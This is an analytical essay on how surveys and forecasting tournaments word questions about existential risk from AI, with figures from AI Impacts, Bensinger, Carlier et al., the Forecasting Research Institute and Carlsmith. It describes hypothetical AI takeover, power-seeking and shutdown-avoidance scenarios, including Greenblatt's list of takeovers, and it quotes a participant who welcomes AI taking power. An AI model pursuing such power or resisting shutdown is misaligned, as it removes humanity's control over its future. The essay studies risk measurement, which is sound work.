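Some researchers object to the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly disliked having to assume that HLMI will exist, and said that almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey asks about human extinction without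 specifying a mechanism or making clear what the AI can do or when.

Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to the five-grade question, which also produced the lower mean, but not to the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which don't assume HLMI. Van Erven's objection is partly right, because without a mechanism, respondents have to imagine their own version of disempowerment, and whether it counts as severe depends on what they imagine. But more detail would not necessarily produce lower numbers. When the survey named a broad mechanism, in the loss-of-control version, the answers went up.

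Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds that people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses from researchers can disprove this. It does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, so its position is close to that of Dietterich, who doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. He would prefer to fund research on each risk.

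AI Impacts also defends the survey against the charge of bias. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the topic. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole sample. Critics also pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please any funder because money for this kind of work has been easy to find.

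These replies address the suspicion that only worried people answered. They address less well the suspicion that the question itself influences people's answers, since someone who has never thought about the subject may be the most open to suggestion. AI Impacts tried different wordings to check for this and got similar medians, but every version mentions human extinction.

### The same words put to a Harvard audience and to language models

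In March 2026 an audience at Harvard University answered a modified form of the general version before and after a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He based the talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who answered both times, out of about 180 who attended. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the talk to the 60–80% range afterwards, and the mean rose from about 50% to 57%.

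The result differs sharply from the researchers' 5% median, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and the question was not quite the same. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out most ways governments might prevent a disaster. They also chose from seven ranges instead of filling in an open box. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no firm opinion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that both changes may have contributed to the difference.

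The talk had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% moved to a higher range and nobody moved to a lower one. None of the 10 self-described experts moved up, and 2 moved down. Since the talk was about extinction, the newcomers probably came to think extinction more likely. But the talk could also have persuaded a listener that disempowerment would be as bad as extinction, which would have changed her answer in the same way.

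In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the general version, word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. More expensive models tended to give higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' answers were closer together but not higher.

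This agreement does not amount to 241 separate opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys. Indeed, 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' later training.

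Unlike the researchers' survey, the prompt also included descriptions of four possible causes of a catastrophe after the question, with examples such as AI-enabled bioterrorism and the displacement of humanity, and a request to choose the most likely one. This could have affected the number. Loss of control over AI made up 88% of the choices. The prompt had no question about how the probability was divided between extinction and disempowerment, or about what would make disempowerment "severe".

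## Asking how much of the future's value will be lost

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. In both, he asked for the probability that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been", rather than the probability of a specific event such as extinction. The questions differed only in the cause of the loss, which was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the safety-research question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the intentions question.

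Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-research question | about 30% | 20% |
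| Intentions question | about 40% | 30% |

These figures are far higher than the 5% medians in the AI Impacts surveys, but most of these respondents worked on AI risk professionally. Their answers also varied widely, with one respondent answering about 2% to both questions and another answering 98% and 96%. On the intentions question, the median was 70% among respondents from MIRI and 26% among those from OpenAI.

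In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, Bensinger invited readers to guess the results before seeing them. Six readers forecast the median for the safety-research question, and five guessed too low.

### The same forecast with different answers

To answer either question, a respondent needs a standard of value, an idea of how good the future could have been, and a view of how large a loss is "drastic". Bensinger gave some help with how good the future could have been. In a note on the safety-research question, he told respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that made a huge effort on technical safety. He suggested imagining a world where ten thousand top researchers, emulated on computers, work for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI, rather than one that is simply given a perfect AI program.

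He gave no such comparison for the intentions question. One respondent asked which two worlds to compare, and settled on the future we should expect and one in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want.

Suppose two respondents, Ana and Tom, make the same forecast:

- 30%: AI systems take over, against the wishes of the people who deployed them.
- 20%: humans stay in charge but waste much of what they could have had, because AI advisers give them subtly bad advice.
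- 50%: humans stay in charge and do as well as they could.

They score the best attainable future at 100 and agree that the wasted future scores 40. Ana thinks a future run by AIs would be nearly worthless and scores it at 5. Tom expects the AIs to lead rich lives and scores it at 85. If they had only takeover in mind, and counted a loss of at least half as drastic, Ana would answer 30% to the intentions question and Tom 0%. Once they include the wasted future, their answers depend on the threshold as follows:

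| Share of value lost that counts as "drastic" | Ana's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 50% | 50% |
| At least half | 50% | 20% |
| At least 90% | 30% | 0% |

Ana's 50% is well above the 30% probability she gives to takeover, because a human-run future can also fall far short of its potential. None of Tom's 20% comes from takeover. Their answers in the top row match, even though they disagree sharply about how bad a takeover would be.

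Answers also depend on how good people think the future could have been. If humanity gets only a few more comfortable centuries on Earth, someone who thinks that was the best we could have had will see little loss, while someone who thinks we could have filled many galaxies with flourishing people may see a drastic one. An optimist about what technology can achieve may therefore report a higher risk than a pessimist.

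A low answer to the safety-research question is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect pessimism about what research can achieve. One respondent answered 20% to that question and 90% to the intentions question, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, mentioned that the problem might be impossible to solve, in which case more research would not have helped.

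### What respondents objected to

Several respondents noticed the difficulty with "less than it could have been". One, who answered 20% to both questions, found the phrase confusing because it could describe either a future far better than the present that might have been better still, or the destruction of the world. This person tried to "split the difference" and would have given a higher answer for the first meaning alone and a lower one for the second, but did not report either estimate.

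Another respondent answered 50% to the intentions question, but only about 15% on what seemed the most plausible narrow reading of it. To get close to the best possible future, we might need advanced AI that broadly does what we want. The world would then fall short if nobody ever built such AI, and on a loose reading of the question, that shortfall counts as AI systems not doing what people wanted. So up to 35 percentage points of this person's answer may be for futures in which AI does no harm.

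A third respondent included the possibility that human preferences are too incoherent for any AI to satisfy. In that case, any AI would shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy those, and people whose preferences had developed slightly differently would dislike the result. The respondent wondered whether this was a central example of lost value. The people in that future would presumably be content with it, so whether it counts as a loss depends on whether their preferences alone determine how good it is.

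Some respondents also objected to using the deployers' intentions as a standard. One pointed out that deployers may want things that are bad for the world, so the future could benefit if their AI systems disobeyed. This respondent answered 56%, but gave 38% when taking the wording literally. Someone else asked whether "wanted" referred to people's current values or to the values they would hold after reflection.

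Most of these comments are about which futures to count, and they show that a respondent's interpretation of the question could change their answer by tens of percentage points. They don't show how much of the spread across all 44 respondents came from interpretation, because many people left no substantive comment, and many of those who did were concerned with ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether AI developers would apply the safety research that existed.

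### Why Bensinger chose the wording

Bensinger considered asking about "existential risk" without defining it, but decided against this because people sometimes confuse the term with extinction risk, or with the risk of losing everything humanity could ever have had. His wording echoed Bostrom's definition, and he expected the survey's title, which used the term, to make the meaning clear.

After Bensinger published the results, a commenter argued that questions about falling short of maximum potential get especially high answers, since humans are unlikely to arrange everything perfectly. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately asked about large relative losses instead of any shortfall from the maximum. Galaxies are moving out of our reach, and by his understanding each day's delay in colonising space puts hundreds of thousands more stars out of reach. Almost any mistake is therefore enormous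 in absolute terms, so a question about absolute losses would barely distinguish one future from another. He considered the loss of a tenth of all reachable galaxies clearly an existential catastrophe, but not the loss of a single galaxy.

Other commenters were surprised that Bensinger set the threshold at a loss of a tenth of the future's value. One quoted Ord, who writes that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Bensinger came to think that Bostrom's view was closer to Ord's than to his own, though he still found it odd not to call a 40% loss an existential catastrophe. Respondents had not seen either threshold. In the example above, raising the threshold from a tenth to nine tenths lowers Tom's answer from 50% to 0%.

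Bensinger said he left "drastically" vague because the exact threshold hardly matters to anyone who thinks an AGI failure would nearly always destroy 98% or more of the future's value. That is true for them, but the 98% is itself a judgment about badness. The vagueness is harmless among people who share Ana's view of takeover, but it does a good deal of harm among those who share Tom's. Bensinger accepted that he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

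One commenter proposed asking instead what fraction of the future's value people expect to be lost. Ana would answer 40.5% (0.30 × 95% + 0.20 × 60%) and Tom 16.5% (0.30 × 15% + 0.20 × 60%). This question needs no threshold and counts large losses more than small ones, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about values.

### Assuming the catastrophe and asking for the cause

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked a similar group a different kind of question. In August 2020 they surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, of whom 75 replied. Respondents were to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

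- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, which training has accidentally led to seek influence, fail catastrophically. Humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI contribute to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe.
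- Someone causes the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose.
- Something else happens.

The second and third scenarios come from an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, who later published separate estimates for AI takeover and for a ruined future. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The median total for the first three, which Carlier and colleagues group together as cases of misaligned AI taking control, was 50%. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one of them. They also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 for random guessing to 6 for the certainty one has about a fair die.

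The question assumes that an existential catastrophe happens, so respondents don't have to say how likely one is, and the outcome is bad by definition. This makes it a better question than Bensinger's for learning what worries people. But respondents' values still affect which events they count as existential catastrophes. Suppose two researchers both give a 20% chance to AI takeover and a 5% chance to a war that kills everyone. The first considers every takeover an existential catastrophe, so takeover makes up 20 of her 25 percentage points of existential risk, and she answers 80%. The second thinks only a quarter of takeovers would be that bad, so takeover makes up 5 of his 10 points, and he answers 50%. A reader might conclude that he is more worried about war than she is, though they give war the same probability.

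The definition of the catastrophe was also very broad. Carlier and colleagues explained in the discussion of their results that it covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a future in which people survive but their "suboptimal use of AI" leaves them permanently and drastically short of their potential. A reader noticed that it also seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an AGI could have prevented if someone had built one. Carlier and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include such cases, but accepted that the instructions should have made this clear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader complained that the definition combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little.

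The survey also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%, compared with a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% on Bensinger's intentions question. If "drastically less" value means an existential catastrophe, Carlier and colleagues' numbers should be at least as high as Bensinger's, because their definition covers war and misuse as well as AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended.

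Clarke suggested that some of his respondents had thought of extinction despite the definition. He also suggested that a future with less value than it could have had sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two surveys used these descriptions to mean roughly the same thing. Bensinger pointed to the answer options. His respondents could enter any number, whereas Carlier and colleagues listed fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

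The samples differed too. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. Without MIRI staff and the people who gave no affiliation, the mean on Bensinger's intentions question drops to 28%, close to the other survey's 23%, but the median is still 26%, compared with 10%. The wording may explain some of this difference, but not necessarily all of it, because both samples were small and the remaining groups were not the same in the two surveys.

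Readers can forget within a few paragraphs how broad the definition is. The Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* correctly reports a median estimate of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, but ends by saying that people in the field mostly assign about 10% to unaligned AI causing human extinction. Someone who gave both median answers, 10% for a catastrophe and 50% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios if one occurs, would put only 5% on a catastrophe of that kind, and some of that 5% would be for futures in which humans survive.

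## Forecasting exercises that define catastrophe by deaths and economic output

Forecasting tournaments need resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding afterwards whether an event has happened. "Extremely bad" would not work as a criterion, because judges with different values could disagree about whether the same outcome met it. Organisers therefore define events by quantities that anyone could in principle check, such as a number of deaths or a fall in economic output. Respondents estimate only the probability of the event, and their views on how bad it would be shouldn't affect their answers.

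Defining catastrophe by deaths and economic output is useful because it gets everyone to forecast the same event, even though nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

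The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so a few thousand survivors would not prevent an event from counting. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), give these median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
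|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups were forecasting a number of deaths, so the gap reflects a disagreement about what will happen. If the question had been about "extremely bad" outcomes, a similar gap could have meant that superforecasters consider rule by machines less bad than experts do. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap.

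The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Their record so far therefore doesn't show which group to believe. Even if one group had clearly done better on those questions, it might have no special skill at forecasting the year 2100.

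In 2026, the Institute again used a 10% threshold when it asked its panel of AI experts about AI killing at least 10% of people. The question covers many disasters short of extinction, but not a takeover in which few people die.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate even when the criteria are clear. In Karger and colleagues' experiment with college graduates, estimates from groups of similar people differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. Values can hardly explain a gap that large. The example odds that some of the graduates saw probably gave them a sense of how small a probability can be. Superforecasters have far more practice with probabilities, but mostly for events that are common enough to check.

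### Who counts as human

An extinction question needs to define who is human, because a respondent might otherwise count uploaded minds or AI systems as survivors. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on human extinction by 2100 that defines humans as biological creatures who descend from people alive around the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or who could have children with them. This excludes AI systems and emulated minds, so the question would resolve as extinction if everyone happily uploaded themselves and left no biological humans behind.

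In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute used a similar rule in a follow-up to its tournament. The rule also counted as human any creature that at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify as *Homo*, which could include some genetically modified descendants. But it made an exception for uploading, so if all humans "choose to become digital entities", no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though no biological humans remain.

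Metaculus and the Institute would therefore classify the same future differently. The exception also depends on consent, and it is unclear whether people consent if they upload because AI systems have left them no other way to make a living. The Institute left unclear cases to a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. The exception covers people who become digital, but not people who appoint AI systems as their heirs and then die out. A successionist who welcomed that future would have to report it as extinction under both rules.

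### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The follow-up ran in April and May 2023 and sought to explain why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. The Institute recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, whom it expected to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

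All of them forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the term a physical definition, under which at least one of these has to happen:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years.
- The human population falls below 1 million and stays there for at least a million years.

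The second and third conditions, called "unrecoverable collapse", must begin before 2100. AI counts as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believe the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. The catastrophe therefore does not have to involve an AI takeover. In discussing a related question, one sceptic, under the alias Blake, pointed out that this rule would probably cover a lethal virus that someone designed with AI, or a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power.

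| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Neither median represents a wider population, because the Institute chose participants because they disagreed. The groups seem to have understood each other, since they could summarise the opposing arguments well, but they hardly changed their forecasts. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously that spring.

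The sceptics' median of 0.12% is less precise than it looks. One sceptic settled on 0.0001% after "endlessly arguing with myself" over the number of zeroes, and admitted there was very little logic in the final choice. Another corrected a typing error that had made the forecast a thousand times too low. Both forecasts stayed far below the median, so these changes didn't affect it, but they suggest that the exact size of the smallest forecasts means little.

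Some sceptics gave low probabilities but were still concerned. One called a 1% risk high. Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

Forecasters could still misunderstand the physical definition. One sceptic raised a forecast of 0.1% partly because they had paid too little attention to collapses that begin before 2100 and lead to extinction long afterwards. The sceptic later cut the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly after working out that output below $1 trillion would mean the death of at least 85% of people. These were mistakes about what the criteria covered, which the sceptic could correct by rereading the text, but rereading would not settle what "extremely bad" covers.

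The participant with the highest forecast of existential catastrophe lowered it from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people don't die out, or not straight away. In one such future, the AI would preserve humans in order to trade with distant aliens. The participant put 10% on a takeover without extinction, which brings the total back to 65%, so they apparently thought takeover was as likely as before even though their forecast of existential catastrophe had fallen.

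The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. The crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected to differ by about 21.5 points once they knew the answer. The project left most of the disagreement unexplained, but differing standards of badness can't have been the main cause, because participants didn't have to judge how bad an outcome would be.

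### Deaths, population and well-being

To test whether the two groups disagreed only about AI's ability to kill the last survivors, the Institute also asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the sceptical group. The sceptics thought this outcome about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so the possibility of survivors did affect their forecasts, but the two groups were still far apart.

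The five-year limit excludes slow disasters. Blake wondered why an immortal AI that wanted humans gone would hurry when it could sterilise them gradually. Such a plan could cause extinction without ever meeting the 60% condition.

At one participant's suggestion, the Institute then asked about a wider range of futures. It defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. For well-being it used the national averages in the World Happiness Report, which come from people's ratings of their own lives from 0 to 10, and took the country in the middle of the ranking. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The median probabilities for 2100 were:

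| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans use AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because humans misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
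| Powerful AI in use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

The concerned participants thought extinction was more likely than the sceptics did, but they also gave nearly three times as much probability to a happy world where people rate their lives above 8. They mainly doubted a future between these extremes, which the sceptics thought quite likely.

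The first six outcomes are the ones the Institute grouped together as bad. Adding up the sceptics' medians shows how much the choice of outcomes affects the risk they appear to report:

- extinction only: 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06%
- extinction or a halved population: 0.06 + 1 = 1.06%
- either of those or very low well-being: 1.06 + 4 + 2.5 = 7.56%

The same people's forecasts give a risk of 0.06% or 7.56%, depending on which outcomes are counted. Most of the 7.56% is for futures in which at least half the population is alive but people are unhappy, and no amount of unhappiness meets the definition of existential catastrophe. The concerned participants' figures rise much less proportionally, from 15.5% to 20.5% to 23.5%.

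Medians don't always add up like this, since a different person can be in the middle on each question. When the Institute asked directly for the probability that one of the six would happen by 2100, the sceptical median was 7.6%, almost the same as the sum, but the concerned median was 35%. Even so, the concerned median is less than five times the sceptical one for the six bad outcomes together, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe.

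The groups' forecasts were closer over the whole thousand years to 3023, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of one of these outcomes and the concerned participants 40%. The sceptics gave a 12% chance of one happening between 2100 and 2200 and 20% between 2200 and 3023, while the concerned participants gave only 3% and 1%. James, another sceptic, explained that his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because it would take time to build a superintelligent AI, for it to go wrong and for it to kill everyone.

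*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presents this as even some sceptics thinking there is a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. Whether "catastrophe" is the right word depends on how bad a period of low well-being would be. The Institute set no minimum duration for such a period, whereas an economic collapse had to last a million years to count. A sceptic's 30% could therefore include the chance of a miserable period from which humanity recovers.

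### The year AI displaces humans

None of these outcomes is defined by who is in control. Some participants and early readers wanted to discuss AI takeover, so the Institute added a question about displacement. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI "has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". In the full statement, AI would by then dominate humans at least as much as humans dominated other species in 2023.

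The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues interpret as giving displacement less than a 50% chance.

The 405-year gap partly reflects a disagreement about technology. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned participants. But the sceptics expected people to remain necessary for many important tasks, and thought AI would need advanced robots to gain power over the physical world. They also thought governments or high costs might prevent powerful AI from being widely used. Some expected humans and AI to merge gradually, which doesn't fit the question neatly.

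Some participants did not consider displacement a bad outcome, and one sceptic seems to have wanted it. This person wrote of a vastly superintelligent AI that "of course it will take power", and said they would be upset in most situations if it did not, because the AI would grow out of human data and goals and so have values at least somewhat favourable to people. Reading this sceptic's low forecast of existential catastrophe as a low forecast of AI control would therefore be wrong.

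The concerned participants' answers also imply that AI control need not be a disaster. Suppose someone held all of that group's median views, and named 2045 because she thought displacement was more likely than not by then. She would give displacement at least a 50% chance before 2100, but the six bad outcomes only 35%. She would therefore give at least a 15% chance to futures in which AI determines what happens and none of the six bad outcomes occurs. Her answers would not show whether she was imagining AI systems that faithfully do what people want or AI rulers that took power by force and treat people well.

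### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questioned these definitions in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. His probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. He thought even the wider definition, which also counts collapses lasting a million years, covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. Someone who accepted that share and gave such a catastrophe a 40% chance would report about 10% under that definition.

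By default, Greenblatt expects the economy to expand massively after a takeover, and he expects whoever is in power to keep some humans around. He listed several takeovers that the definition misses:

- AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. They leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is enough to support an enormous population.
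- AI systems gain control of an AI company, then of a powerful country, and slowly acquire the rest. Killing large numbers of people is never a useful move for them.
- AI systems negotiate for legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything.
- AI systems keep people alive for purposes of their own, and force them to do things they never agreed to.
- AI systems kill nearly everyone but preserve some people frozen, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

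Greenblatt calls all of these existential catastrophes because humanity loses control over its future and misses out on most of what it could have achieved. He accepts that people may disagree about how bad the second and third would be, since everyone alive could still live a full life with reasonable resources. His "quarter" therefore combines a forecast of how AI systems would treat people with a judgment that losing the long-run future is catastrophic. Someone who cared only about people alive today could share his forecast but think the definition misses much less.

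The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, which is based on humanity's long-term potential. It interviewed experts but could not find satisfactory criteria for judging whether that potential had been destroyed, or whether humanity had entered a dystopia from which it would never recover. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk, and the Institute believed the forecasts supported this view, at least for this sample.

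There is some evidence for this. The participant who moved from 65% to 55% put only 10% on takeover without extinction, so the definition covered most of the takeover risk this person saw. Riley, another concerned participant, argued that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of people would very likely not care about sparing the rest, and might kill them for their resources or to end their resistance. But the Institute had sought participants likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe, as it defined the term, above 10%. Someone who expected AI rulers to leave humans alive would have been less likely to qualify, so the sample may make the definition look more complete than it is.

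Greenblatt also found the displacement question hard to interpret. He asked whether it covered humans who defer to AI advisers that truly represent their interests, humans who gradually turn themselves into AIs, or humans who carefully choose AI successors to control their resources. The Institute agreed that the question could include good outcomes and was unclear about humans merging with AI, and called it "highly imperfect". It still thought the gap between 2045 and 2450 showed a major difference in how the two groups expect the world to develop.

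Greenblatt suggested asking how powerful AI will be. One proposed question was when AI systems will be as far above present-day humans in ability as humans are above field mice. Another was when civilisation will usefully harness more than a hundredth of the sun's yearly output. This second question assumes that some civilisation survives and wants a great deal of energy. Both questions would avoid the issue of who is in charge, so, as the Institute pointed out, they wouldn't measure takeover either.

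For takeover itself, Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is close to a physical test, but it would also count a benevolent AI guardian that people had freely appointed. The Institute wanted to focus on AI control of resources and power, and Greenblatt added a condition to exclude welcome successors. The condition requires either that nobody intended the AI systems to take over from humans, or that the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better to have kept control or to have had better-aligned AIs. He regretted that the definition had to be so complex. The condition also makes the definition depend on values again, but they are now the values of the people who handed over power, and a forecaster could try to predict what those people would think.

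*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has much the same difficulty. It separates extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses "meaningful influence" over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it, though it may remain prosperous. This definition covers most of Greenblatt's examples, but a judge would have to decide how much influence is meaningful. Reasonable judges could disagree about, for example, a world where people vote on everything except what the AI systems do in space.

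### The designer's value judgment

When designers fix a threshold, they decide which outcomes are bad enough to count, and respondents no longer have to. The Institute's questions would classify some possible futures as follows:

| Future before 2100 | 10% die in five years | Extinction or million-year collapse | 60% die in five years | One of the six bad outcomes | AI displaces humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
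| AIs quickly kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIs quickly kill 40% of people, take over and keep the rest comfortable | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| AIs take over by force, kill almost nobody and keep people comfortable | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| People willingly hand control to AIs that serve them well | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Terrorists use powerful AI to make a virus that quickly kills 70% of people, and humanity recovers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
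| A human dictatorship uses powerful AI to keep nearly everyone miserable | No | No | No | Yes | No |

In the second future, more than 3 billion people die, but it isn't one of the six bad outcomes because the population stays above half its 2023 level. If the survivors rate their lives above 8, this future belongs in the category with the highest well-being. The third and fourth futures have the same entry in every column, so none of these questions distinguishes an AI takeover from a handover that people wanted, which many people would consider the most important difference in the table.

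A small change in the criteria can change whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe. In a separate forecast of economic growth, the Institute excluded production by AI systems that humans don't control, but its published definition of existential catastrophe has no such exclusion. With that exclusion, a takeover that left people producing less than $1 trillion a year for a million years would have counted as an unrecoverable collapse, however fast the AI economy grew. Some of the futures on Greenblatt's list might then have qualified, even if participants' expectations about AI stayed the same.

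Deaths and economic output are useful measures because people can count them and nearly everyone agrees that extinction or the death of most of humanity would be terrible. A government can therefore use the forecast without first finding out what the forecasters value. But people disagree about the futures that cause the most trouble in mixed questions, such as comfortable life under AI rule or replacement by AI with consent, and thresholds based on deaths and output leave these futures out. A sceptic's 0.12% is thus an estimate of the probability of extinction or near-total collapse, and is compatible with almost any probability of AI takeover.

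A physical definition does let readers see what it leaves out. Greenblatt could list takeovers that fell outside the Institute's criteria and estimate their share of the risk, because the criteria were explicit. Nobody could do the same for the respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance, since each of them decided privately what counted as extremely bad.

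## Estimates that make badness the last step

Questions about deaths and economic output leave out takeovers that people survive. A forecaster can include these takeovers and still separate predictions from values by first estimating the probability of a takeover, described in neutral terms, and then asking whether it would be a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, takes this approach. It breaks the case for concern into six premises, and only the last is about whether the outcome would be bad.

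### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they represent fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would achieve. Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

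| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
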